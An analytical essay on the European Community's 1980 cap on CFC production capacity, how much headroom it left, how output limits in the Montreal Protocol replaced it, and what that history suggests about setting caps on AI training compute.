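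The cap was loosest in 1982, when the Council fixed the figure at 480,000 tonnes. In 1984 the unused part of the cap was still enough to supply every refrigerator maker, foam factory and solvent user in the Community one and a half times over. Even in 1976, when output peaked before the mid-1980s recovery, the same limit would have left headroom of 47 percent.

New members make these comparisons slightly less exact. The Commission's output totals include Greece from 1981, but the capacity figure of 480,000 tonnes probably does not, because the Council counted production lines as they stood in March 1980, before Greece joined, and counted ten producers, the same number as in the 1970s. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade* (1986) noted that the Community's enlargement had since added three producers and that the capacity figure "could be revised".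 Spain, which had CFC plants, joined in 1986, and that year's output figure probably includes it. Counting the new members' output but not their capacity makes the headroom look smaller than it was.

Officials knew about the spare capacity from the start. On 16 June 1980, less than twelve weeks after the Council adopted the freeze, the European Commission told ministers that there was "already an over-capacity situation". It was arguing against cutting aerosol use much beyond 30 percent. Spray cans in the Community used 45 percent of the producers' output in 1979, so a deeper cut would have left more equipment idle. The Commission did not discuss what a ban on new capacity could achieve when the industry already had too much.

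The aerosol cut also made the cap looser. When a producer sold less propellant, it could use the same equipment to make gas for foam or refrigerators. If aerosol sales had stayed at their 1976 level and nothing else had changed, output in 1984 would have been about 384,000 tonnes, and the headroom would have been 25 percent instead of 49. The two parts of the 1980 Decision therefore worked against each other, because the more governments reduced spray can use, the longer other uses could grow before any producer needed a new plant.

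### How soon output could have reached the limit

Steady growth would have used up the headroom eventually. If output grows at a constant rate each year, then after *t* years it is

output × (1 + growth rate)^*t*

Setting this equal to the cap and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the time until the cap binds:

years until binding = ln(cap / output) / ln(1 + growth rate)

With the 1983 output of 310,193 tonnes and growth of 3 percent a year, this is

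ln(480,000 / 310,193) / ln(1.03) = 0.4366 / 0.0296 ≈ 14.8 years

so output would have reached the cap around 1998. Other growth rates give very different dates.

| Growth in output from 1983 | Years until the cap binds | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 44 | 2027 |
| 2% a year | 22 | 2005 |
| 3% a year | 15 | 1998 |
| 5% a year | 9 | 1992 |
| 7% a year | 6 | 1989 |

The growth rate of output affects when the cap would have limited production more than modest changes to the cap do. If the Council had set the limit 10 percent lower, at 432,000 tonnes, and output had grown at 3 percent a year, production would have reached the cap only three and a half years sooner.

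By the middle of the decade, output was growing faster than 3 percent a year. It rose by 5.6 percent a year between 1982 and 1984, a pace that would have brought it to the cap in 1991. Reported output rose by 7.4 percent a year between 1984 and 1986, though some of that increase probably came from Spain. But 1982 was a poor year for sales, so growth measured from then partly reflects a recovery, and output was no higher in 1984 than in 1976.

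### The Commission's estimate of 2000

The European Commission calculated its date of 2000 differently. It assumed that aerosol sales and exports would stay constant while the Community's non-aerosol uses kept growing at their average rate for 1976 to 1983.

The paper does not show the calculation, but the sales figures reproduce it. Non-aerosol sales in the Community rose from 67,105 tonnes in 1976 to 102,525 in 1983, or 6.2 percent a year. Aerosol sales and exports came to 205,124 tonnes in 1983. If these stayed the same, non-aerosol sales could grow to

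480,000 − 205,124 = 274,876 tonnes

before they filled the Community's plants. This is 2.68 times their 1983 level, and

ln(2.68) / ln(1.062) ≈ 16 years

On this path output is about 475,000 tonnes in 1999 and 492,000 in 2000, so the Commission's date follows from its assumptions. (The calculation ignores the small difference between output and sales in any one year.)

The assumptions are much less secure than the arithmetic. The average of 6.2 percent hides a marked slowdown.

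| Sales in the Community (tonnes) | 1976 | 1980 | 1982 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam plastics | 42,154 | 61,859 | 65,627 | 69,445 |
| Refrigeration | 20,773 | 21,174 | 21,245 | 23,064 |
| Solvents and other uses | 4,178 | 7,353 | 8,178 | 10,563 |
| All non-aerosol uses | 67,105 | 90,386 | 95,050 | 103,072 |

Non-aerosol sales grew by 7.7 percent a year from 1976 to 1980, but by only 3.3 percent a year from 1980 to 1984, even with Greece added to the later totals. Foam accounted for three quarters of the increase over the whole period. Refrigeration grew by only 11 percent inside the Community, while UNEP reported growth of about 40 percent outside it.

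If non-aerosol uses had kept growing from 1983 at the slower rate, with exports and aerosols constant, output would not have reached the cap until about 2013. But exports grew by 13 percent in 1984 alone, and the Commission acknowledged that any increase would bring the date forward. If exports had grown by 6.2 percent a year along with the non-aerosol uses, output would have passed the cap in 1994. The year 2000 was a reasonable guess within a range of about twenty years, and even 1994 was more than a decade after the Council adopted the freeze.

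### The American alternative

The output cap that Blum announced in Oslo was set at the American industry's 1979 level of about 250,000 tonnes a year. It would have left almost no room above existing production, so it would have limited output as soon as demand grew. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, expected US production to grow by 7 percent a year.

On 7 October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes a rule an agency is considering and asks for comments before the agency drafts it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA to propose a curb on anti-ozone chemicals*, the EPA thought only substantial cuts in emissions would be acceptable in the long run, but it would settle for "no growth" while it tried to persuade other countries to act.

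In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), Robert Rabin explained why the EPA preferred a freeze. Rabin was a law professor who had worked at the agency in 1979 and 1980, and he favoured its approach. The EPA had considered waiting for better evidence, but this might have encouraged other governments to wait too. It had also considered large cuts, but the United States produced only about a third of world emissions. The agency calculated that if Americans immediately cut emissions by 70 percent and nobody else did anything, the eventual ozone loss would be 26 percent instead of 32 percent. It also worried that foreign producers would see the American cut as a reason to relax. A freeze would stop American growth and leave deeper cuts until other countries took similar steps.

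The agency leaned towards using marketable permits to divide up the permitted amount. Companies that used CFCs would have needed permits for their purchases, measured by the amount of chlorine in each type of CFC, and could have traded the permits with one another. A company that could recycle its solvent cheaply might have sold permits to a maker of car air conditioners that had no good substitute for CFCs. Rabin thought the EPA could enforce the system mainly by requiring the five American producers to keep adequate sales records.

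The EPA did not turn its 1980 notice into a rule. It gave some of the reasons in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (Federal Register, 1987). Newer models that accounted for rising methane and carbon dioxide had made the problem seem less urgent. World CFC use had also been fairly flat in the early 1980s, partly because other countries had restricted aerosols and partly because an economic downturn had slowed the growth of other uses.

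The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued the EPA to make it regulate. Under the settlement, the agency had to propose limits by 1 December 1987 or explain why it would not. It proposed a freeze on production, this time at the 1986 level, as part of implementing the new Montreal Protocol. By then American output of the four main CFCs was about 300,000 tonnes, according to the British industry estimates in Hansard (1987). If the two figures cover roughly the same gases, the delay had raised the level of the proposed freeze by a fifth.

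### The same ceiling in Europe

If the Council had adopted the American rule, Community output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 could not have exceeded its 1979 level of 304,238 tonnes. This ceiling would have limited output much sooner than the capacity cap, but not in 1980, 1981 or 1982, when falling aerosol sales kept output below it.

| Year | Actual output compared with a ceiling of 304,238 tonnes |
|---|---|
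| 1980 | 8,520 tonnes below |
| 1981 | 4,094 tonnes below |
| 1982 | 15,259 tonnes below |
| 1983 | 5,955 tonnes above |
| 1984 | 17,971 tonnes above |
| 1986 | About 67,800 tonnes above |

The excess in 1983 was small enough that Greek output might explain it. The excess in 1984 was three times as large, so a ceiling would probably have restricted producers by then. They could have stayed within it by selling 16 percent less gas for spray cans, or by keeping exports at their 1979 level.

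An output ceiling would still have had only a modest benefit up to 1984. Output was above the ceiling in two years, by a total of about 23,900 tonnes, or 1.6 percent of what the Community's producers made between 1980 and 1984. The ceiling would have mattered mainly because the excess was growing. By 1986 producers would have had to make 18 percent less than they did, though some of that difference probably comes from Spain, whose output the ceiling for the old members would not have included.

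A binding ceiling would also have caused a shortage, which the capacity cap did not, so rising prices would probably have started pushing companies out of CFC aerosols in 1983 or 1984.

This comparison is a little unfair to the ministers of 1980. They did not know how quickly aerosol sales would fall or when the economy would recover, and a government willing to accept a limit on capacity might have vetoed one on output. But they knew that producers had excess capacity, which was enough to predict that a limit on output would restrict production sooner than a limit on capacity.

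### The gases outside the cap

The Council also left out CFC-113 and CFC-114, whose output was growing much faster.

| Output in the Community (tonnes) | 1976 | 1984 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 326,433 | 322,209 | −1.3% |
| CFC-113 and CFC-114 | 23,524 | 53,568 | +127.7% |
| All four | 349,957 | 375,777 | +7.4% |

European output of the two gases in the 1980 Decision fell slightly, but total output rose when CFC-113 and CFC-114 are included. The producers had agreed to report the combined total for CFC-113 and CFC-114 only if it exceeded 45,000 tonnes in a year, so no totals were published for most of the years in between. From the 1984 figure, UNEP calculated that this combined total must have risen by at least 19 percent in that year alone.

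Most of the growth came from solvents. Sales of CFC-113 and CFC-114 to solvent and other users in the Community rose from 11,861 tonnes to 31,344, and exports from 5,183 tonnes to 12,873. Electronics makers used CFC solvents to clean circuit boards, as Rabin describes, and their industry was expanding.

The growth in CFC-113 and CFC-114 would almost certainly have happened without the 1980 Decision, so it was not evasion of the cap. Companies switch to an unregulated substitute when a rule makes the regulated product scarce or expensive, and the cap did neither. The objection is that the Council left the fastest-growing part of the industry free to expand.

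The producers might have made some of the extra CFC-113 and CFC-114 on the part-time lines that the Council had apparently counted towards the 480,000 tonnes at their full yearly capacity. If so, the usable headroom was smaller than the official figures imply. Even if every tonne of CFC-113 and CFC-114 had displaced a tonne of potential CFC-11 or CFC-12, the producers could still have made about 426,000 tonnes of the two capped gases in 1984. That would have given them plenty of headroom, at 32 percent instead of 49.

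A broader cap might have limited output within the decade. If the Council had frozen capacity for all four gases at the 422,000 tonnes that Kendall and colleagues estimated in 1978, the headroom would have been only 12 percent in 1984. Output of the four reached 438,000 tonnes in 1986, according to Hansard, which would have exceeded that cap unless Spain supplied at least 16,000 tonnes of it. The estimate was rough, and the producers might have persuaded ministers to accept a higher one. Even so, with a different choice of gases and method of counting capacity, the cap might have limited output in the mid-1980s, whereas nobody expected the actual cap to do so before 2000.

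### Whether the cap stopped a new plant

A capacity cap could have an effect before output reaches it. A company that expects demand to grow might want to build capacity years in advance, and the cap would stop it. Blum seemed to think this had already happened when she said in April 1980 that the Community had "curtailed new investments" in CFC plants. But the Decision was only three weeks old and she did not mention any cancelled project, so she was probably just describing the rule.

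The Commission also named no plant that was cancelled because of the cap. Its 1985 paper was written to persuade sceptical governments that the cap worked, and such an example would have been its best evidence. A company that had lost a profitable investment would surely have complained, yet the Commission reported no particular problem. This does not prove that the cap never stopped a project, because producers kept their plans secret and governments mostly applied the rules through voluntary agreements, which might have discouraged a project before it became public.

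Canada and Australia offer a rough comparison, because UNEP's summaries of their rules list restrictions or agreements on aerosols but no limit on capacity. Canada's capacity had stayed at 31,400 tonnes a year since 1976, and its plants made 16,400 tonnes in 1984, about half of that. Australia could make 25,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year, made about 12,000 and reported no plans to change its capacity. In both countries, idle capacity seems to have been enough to deter expansion. The European industry was using somewhat more of its capacity, about two thirds, but had little more reason to expand.

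Even if the Community as a whole had spare capacity, an individual company could have been short of it. Suppose ten producers of equal size use 65 percent of their capacity on average. Two could be running at 95 percent and the other eight at 57.5 percent. The two busy companies might want to expand, and the cap would stop them unless another company closed a line. But they could also buy CFCs from a competitor with spare capacity. The Commission's statistics exclude sales between producers to avoid counting the same gas twice, which indicates that such sales took place. In this case the cap would have changed which company made the gas but had little effect on total output.

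The rule was strictest in countries that had no CFC industry. The Council of the European Communities applied it to each member state separately, so a country with no capacity could not add any. Belgium, which made no CFCs, had its own ban on increasing capacity, according to UNEP. This ruled out any new producer there, but the ten established producers had more than 150,000 tonnes of unused capacity between them, which would probably have been enough to deter new entrants anyway.

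The cap might have begun to affect investment in the second half of the 1980s. Headroom was down to 29 percent in 1986 and output was growing by about 7 percent a year, so producers could have expected to fill their plants by about 1990. A company that wanted new equipment by then would have had to start planning. But the European Community's *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (December 1986) suggested a limit on output, which gave producers a better reason not to build, because a new plant might never have been allowed to run.

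## How limits on output replaced the capacity cap

The diplomatic conference in Vienna could not choose between the capacity cap and the Toronto Group's plan, so on 22 March 1985 it adopted a convention on research and cooperation, with no limits on CFCs. In a speech eighteen months later, printed in UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), Richard Benedick said that two blocs of industrial countries had in effect told each other, "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" He said other countries had looked on sceptically and said almost nothing.

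In May 1985 UNEP's Governing Council called for a workshop on ways to control CFCs and for a draft protocol in 1987. When negotiations resumed in December 1986, the Community suggested limiting companies' production instead of their production capacity.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large share of the ozone above their station was disappearing each spring. The models that both sides relied on had not predicted this. This was especially awkward for the Commission, which had used those models to argue that CFC output could safely keep growing.

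However, the ozone hole had little formal role in the talks. In September 1986 R. T. Watson advised the workshop not to let it influence the approach to a protocol. He said scientists needed a year or two to study it, and governments could re-examine their policies afterwards. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their forecasts for nine sets of controls. They predicted that a true global freeze on CFC emissions would keep the ozone loss below 2 percent until 2050, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

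But the delegates all knew about the ozone hole. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that UNEP's deputy director opened the December 1986 talks by mentioning that the hole had been deepening for ten years, and that Argentina's representative was worried about ozone loss near the tip of South America. In his ADST interview, Robert Reinstein calls the hole's discovery one of the big events affecting the negotiations. The discovery probably made governments more willing to accept strict limits, but it does not explain why those limits should apply to output, because a low enough capacity cap would also have cut emissions. The workshop comes closer to explaining that choice.

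### What the workshop found about capacity caps

The first session, in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986, was meant to establish the facts about CFC production and use. UNEP had sent more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies, according to its *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986). The experts could not agree on a growth forecast for CFC-11 and CFC-12, so they settled for testing policies against growth rates from 0 to 5 percent a year.

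Two industry representatives in Rome weakened the case for the capacity cap, perhaps more than they intended. J. F. D. Mills of CEFIC said that the environmental threat and the prospect of further regulation would deter companies from investing in more CFC capacity. Strobach, an American speaker, said that American industry knew of no plans to expand CFC-11 and CFC-12 capacity in the United States, Europe or Japan. If they were right, a freeze on capacity would have banned expansion that the main producers did not intend to undertake.

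At the Rome session, a Du Pont representative estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs, while Mills thought they would cost eight to ten times as much. The chairman of the discussion on technology observed that innovation closely followed the price of CFCs, which the capacity cap had not raised.

The second session took place in Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September 1986, and compared the policies themselves. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, used a simulation to estimate how much chlorine each policy would allow to build up in the atmosphere by 2075. (The level in 1987 was about 2.5 parts per billion.)

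| Policy for CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Chlorine in 2075 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| No controls, output growing by 1% a year | 14 |
| Limits on particular uses, such as an aerosol ban | 12 to 14 |
| Output capped at existing capacity | About 11 |
| Output capped at its 1984 level | 7 |

In this model, capping output at its 1984 level prevented more than twice as much chlorine as capping it at existing capacity. Mintzer concluded that limits on production could work if governments set them well below capacity, and that neither the Community's plan nor a global aerosol ban was adequate. The estimates for aerosol bans are probably too pessimistic, because he assumed that CFCs kept out of spray cans would find buyers elsewhere. (One figure also looks wrong. UNEP's summary gives 7 parts per billion for a 95 percent cut in production by 2025, the same as for a freeze.)

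Stephen Seidel of the EPA got a worse result for the capacity cap. He calculated that average ozone loss would reach 7 percent in 2050 and 14 percent in 2075 if every country could have as much CFC capacity per person as the Community. The Community's capacity was 480,000 tonnes a year for some 271 million people, or 1.77 kilograms per person. For a world population of nearly 5 billion, the same allowance would be about 8.7 million tonnes a year, when the world was making about 780,000 tonnes of the two gases. Seidel's cap was therefore far looser than the worldwide freeze that the Community had proposed, which he rejected as unfair to countries without plants. His figures show how hard it would have been to extend the European rule on equal terms, but they are little evidence of how well a freeze would have protected ozone.

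Other speakers questioned the cap's incentives. Stephen Andersen, also of the EPA, agreed that it would eventually raise prices and bring about the cheapest reductions, but he saw little immediate reason for anyone to cut emissions or develop substitutes. Some experts replied that European companies were already doing research, even though output had not reached the cap. If so, the companies could have been preparing for stricter rules.

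The cap might even have encouraged construction. Some experts pointed out that talk of a future capacity freeze gave countries a reason to build plants before it took effect. American companies had voluntarily cut their CFC-11 and CFC-12 capacity by about 30 percent in recent years, while European capacity had not fallen. The American aerosol ban could account for much of the difference, but a freeze may also discourage closures, since a company that scraps a production line cannot be sure of permission to replace it.

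David Pearce, an economist at University College London, defended the Community's approach in a paper for the Commission, largely on the grounds the Commission had given in 1985. He preferred a cap to a tax on emissions because demand responded so little to price that the tax would have to be "punitively high". By the same reasoning, a cap that caused a shortage would raise prices steeply. Pearce argued for a cap "at an appropriate level", which left open whether 480,000 tonnes was appropriate.

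James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation compared the cost of regulating immediately with the cost of waiting five to ten years for better science and then, if necessary, making deeper cuts to reach the same total emissions. Under a broad range of assumptions, immediate regulation was cheaper if the chance of needing reductions was above roughly 30 to 50 percent. A government could therefore doubt that cuts would be needed and still save money, on average, by starting early.

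### The Community's paper of December 1986

The European Community presented its new ideas in Geneva on 2 December 1986, as a basis for discussion rather than a formal position. It suggested that existing producers limit their output from some date after the protocol took effect. The limit could be their 1986 output or another level still to be chosen. It would apply to CFC-11 and CFC-12, but the Community was open to including other substances for which there were reliable economic data. The Community had such data for CFC-113 and CFC-114. It was also interested in weighting each gas by its ability to destroy ozone.

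A freeze at the 1986 level would have removed the 29 percent headroom that the capacity cap left. Any growth in demand would then have created the shortage that the Commission's economic argument depended on. Companies also had little chance to earn a higher limit by producing more, because 1986 was nearly over.

The Community also no longer called any particular amount of growth safe, and it acknowledged that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of emissions. It proposed a "pragmatic" first stage, followed by a comprehensive review on a definite timetable. This was close to the Toronto Group's earlier argument that governments should act first and adjust the numbers later.

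The Community still wanted to regulate the companies that made CFCs. The paper argued that CFCs could not be emitted if they were not produced, and that the sources of emissions were too numerous to control quickly. It conceded that quotas on use "could be attractive", but said that they required detailed trade data that did not exist. It promised special provisions for developing countries and added that major new investment was unlikely. One delegate replied that freezing production at the 1986 level would give current producers a monopoly, a complaint critics had also made about the capacity cap.

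The United States wanted to go much further. According to UNEP, the US proposed a freeze at or near then-current levels, followed by scheduled reductions of perhaps 95 percent. The Community was not ready to negotiate on this proposal and asked to postpone the next session from February to April 1987 because its ministers would not discuss their position until late March. Several delegations objected that everyone had known the February date since September 1985.

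### Why the treaty counts both production and consumption

By the end of April 1987 the Community had accepted a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by an automatic 20 percent cut. According to UNEP's record, the Community still offered these limits only for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Scientists at the same session calculated that these two gases accounted for about 70 percent of the predicted damage from current production, and CFC-113 for 12 percent. They recommended regulating all the long-lived CFCs together, because companies could otherwise replace one with another.

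The harder dispute was about what to limit. The Community wanted to limit production, which the Americans thought would favour European exporters. The United States and the Nordic countries wanted to limit consumption, defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

As a compromise, the Community offered to control imports as well as production. It warned that it would find it extremely difficult to go further towards controlling consumption.

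Reinstein told ADST that he and a friend from the Commission came up with the solution of limiting production and consumption separately over dinner and too much beer. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked Ingrid Kokeritz of Sweden to do it. UNEP's report fits this account reasonably well, since it contains a draft formula, based on Swedish and Community proposals, that limits both quantities from the second stage onwards. But half of the idea predated the dinner, because Kokeritz had already argued at Leesburg for controlling each country's net use.

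The double limit stopped producing countries from keeping all their output for themselves. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes in 1986, exported 40 and used 60. If a treaty halves both production and consumption, the country can make 50 tonnes but use only 30 at home, so it must export at least 20 if it makes the full 50. A limit on consumption alone would have let the country keep expanding production for export to states outside the treaty.

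### The Montreal controls

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the limits for CFCs as percentages of each country's 1986 level.

| Start of the first 12-month period | Consumption | Production | Production with the full allowance |
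|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The limit in the first row was what each country had actually made and used, which removed the capacity cap's excessive headroom and avoided the engineering judgements involved in measuring capacity. The limits in the later rows fell over time. If Community companies had cut each gas equally, the 50 percent limit would have allowed them to make about 186,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, well under half of the 480,000 tonnes in the 1982 Decision.

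The Protocol's last cut would happen automatically unless two thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided against it. Community ministers, by contrast, had needed unanimity to tighten their earlier controls. The parties would also review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter. Like the capacity figure, the 20 and 50 percent cuts were not based on a known safe level of chlorine, but governments now had a procedure for correcting them.

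The Protocol also limited CFC-113 and CFC-114, whose production had been free to grow. It set one limit for a group of five CFCs, with each gas weighted by its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a company that made 10 tonnes less CFC-12 could make 12.5 tonnes more CFC-113. Companies could choose which gases to cut, but they could not avoid the limit by switching among the five.

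The production allowance was for supplying developing countries and for industrial rationalisation, the treaty's term for transferring permitted production between countries to save money or cover shortages after plant closures. Reinstein told ADST that companies do not run plants below about 70 percent of capacity. If two plants must halve their combined output, closing one and running the other at full capacity is cheaper than running both at half. The Protocol allowed this to some extent, whereas the Council had frozen capacity without saying whether one member state could expand when another closed a plant.

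Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay the controls for ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. That limit was about a sixth of the capacity per person that Seidel had calculated for the Community. The allowance and the delay made the treaty fairer to countries without CFC plants, but they also allowed world output to rise above its 1986 level. They did not entirely resolve the complaint about monopoly, because existing producers would make the extra CFCs under the allowance.

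The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join it. Parties had to ban CFC imports from these countries within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to them when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne sold there would leave one tonne less for customers at home.

### The Community's own verdict

The Community carried out the Protocol through *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3322/88* (Council of the European Communities, 1988), whose preamble describes the 1980 and 1982 Decisions as controls "of limited effect" that covered only two substances. The Council repeated the phrase in 1991, when it ordered an end to CFC production by 30 June 1997, with possible exceptions for essential uses until the end of 1999. The production figures support this description, which if anything overstates the capacity cap's effect, even though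 ministers introducing a stricter law have some reason to belittle the old one.

Unlike the earlier law, the 1988 Regulation applied directly to companies. It limited each producer's output and its sales and use inside the Community. Every six months, producers had to send the Commission their figures for production, sales, trade and stocks, which the Commission would keep confidential. They could transfer their sales rights to one another. Imports had a separate quota of 2,321 weighted tonnes a year, equal to their 1986 level and roughly 1 percent of the Community's CFC use. Because imports were so small, the ministers could control nearly all consumption through the producers, and they wrote that the structure of the market made it appropriate to control "supply rather than demand".

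That wording could have come from the Commission's defence of the capacity cap, which suggests that the cap had accustomed Europe to regulating producers. This preference probably helped to put a production limit into the Protocol beside the consumption limit that others wanted, but it also made the Community slow to accept limits on consumption. A government could arrive at the idea of limiting output without a capacity cap, as the EPA did when it proposed limiting American output in 1980.

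The other reading is that the cap delayed an agreement. It certainly contributed to the deadlock at Vienna, because it let the Community defend a policy that required nothing new of its own industry. The delay did some harm, since 1986 became the baseline year and the Community's output of the four main CFCs was 17 percent higher that year than in 1984, though some of the increase probably came from Spain joining. But the Toronto Group was also defending its own past policy, and the other countries were doing little to press for a treaty. Only seven countries had ratified the Vienna Convention by December 1986, so a protocol adopted with it might not have taken effect much before 1989. It would also have been weaker, because neither side had proposed halving total production.

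The cap therefore more likely caused some delay than prepared European companies for real limits. Before 1988 the producers gave the Commission only their combined totals, and there is no sign that the cap ever made any of them refuse an order.

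## What the episode shows about setting AI compute caps

A compute cap can limit the chips that companies own, which resembles the European cap on production capacity, or the calculations they run on those chips, which resembles a cap on output.

The usual yardstick for chips is the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia that can do 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents. They count calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. To make a model, a company carries out a training run, in which the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. The size of the run is

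FLOP = number of chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch gives an estimate. At top speed, the chips would have performed about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Epoch estimates that they performed about 5 × 10^26, or roughly 57 percent of the maximum.

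The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total CFC production in a year, whereas most proposed compute caps apply to each training run separately. A company limited to 10^27 FLOP per run could still do ten runs of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Running at half their top speed, those chips could do about 250 such runs in a year.

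Supporters of AI compute caps mainly fear the single most capable model, so they limit the largest training run rather than total compute. The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, by contrast, depends on the total amount released, regardless of which plant made them.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead it. The main limits are:

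- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may do more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

The draft treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop countries from stockpiling them. This is the draft's closest equivalent to the European capacity cap. The draft gives no figure, but the limit should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion".

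Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023; current version March 2025) proposes a much higher limit. Its appendixes give example caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. American companies would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those in two other plans from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25.

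One plan therefore sets a ban at 10^25 FLOP, while two others require paperwork at that level. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, and Epoch AI uses it to list the models likely to be affected. A company that crosses the Act's threshold may carry on, but it must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Because this is a reporting threshold, not a cap, it has no headroom in the sense that the European CFC limit did. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, had a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

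None of these plans appears to use the European CFC limits as a precedent. Scher and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol as an example of a treaty that the US Congress carried out by amending domestic law. Their precedents for limits on quantities come from arms control, including the 1922 Washington treaty on warships. The comparison with the CFC cap is therefore an inference from the two records, and neither side of the debate over compute caps is known to have made it.

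### Which caps would bind today

The table compares each training cap with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Headroom is negative when a cap is below the present level.

| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Headroom | Would it bind now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | −99.8% | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | −98% | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 100% | Probably |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 100% | Probably |

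The lowest cap would affect far more than the leading companies. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Companies could keep running these models but could not train new ones on the same scale. The cap is deliberately low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The European ministers, by contrast, set their limit on production capacity about 60 percent above what the industry was making.

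Whether a cap of 10^27 FLOP would bind depends on how large companies' training runs have been since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Little public information is available, and Epoch has had limited data on the leading companies' runs since early 2025. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud took about 10^27 FLOP each. This is a guess at what was feasible, based on how much computation 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months. If it is right, the cap would leave no room above the largest existing runs.

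According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, five times the cap.

Companies have the equipment to go past 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could do that much computation in 16 days at half of top speed. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was training Grok 5 there in May 2026, according to a company filing that Willison (2026) quotes. At least one company probably wants to use machines like these to go past 10^27 FLOP.

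The cap was much looser when the current version of Aguirre's essay appeared. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The headroom then was at most 900 percent, compared with 55 percent for the European cap in 1983. The AI industry has probably used up its headroom in less than two years.

Aguirre's cap on running models is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as one system. A rate of 10^20 FLOP per second is about what 100,000 H100s can do at top speed. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of them to run models for its customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The whole service would be at nearly nine times the limit if it counted as one system, but each conversation would be far below the limit if counted separately.

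The appendixes define the rate as the computation behind each output divided by the time between outputs, but suggest approximating it with the cluster's total speed. The two could differ greatly for a service that answers thousands of people at once. The Community had the same kind of problem with production lines that made CFC-12 for only part of the year.

The drafts do settle some other measurement questions in advance. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a company could not shrink its total by using lower-precision arithmetic. Aguirre covers distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's total would include the computation that went into the large one.

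### How quickly headroom disappears

The formula for the time until the European cap would bind also works here. Headroom of 55 percent lasts about 15 years when use grows by 3 percent a year. If it grows 4.5-fold, the same headroom lasts

ln(1.55) / ln(4.5) ≈ 0.29 years

or three and a half months. The next table uses current growth rates. The figure of 2.6 is the growth in computing capacity over the past year, from a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

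| Headroom | CFC output growing 3% a year | Computing capacity growing 2.6-fold | Largest training run growing fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15 years | 5.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 100% | 23 years | 8.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 900% | 78 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |

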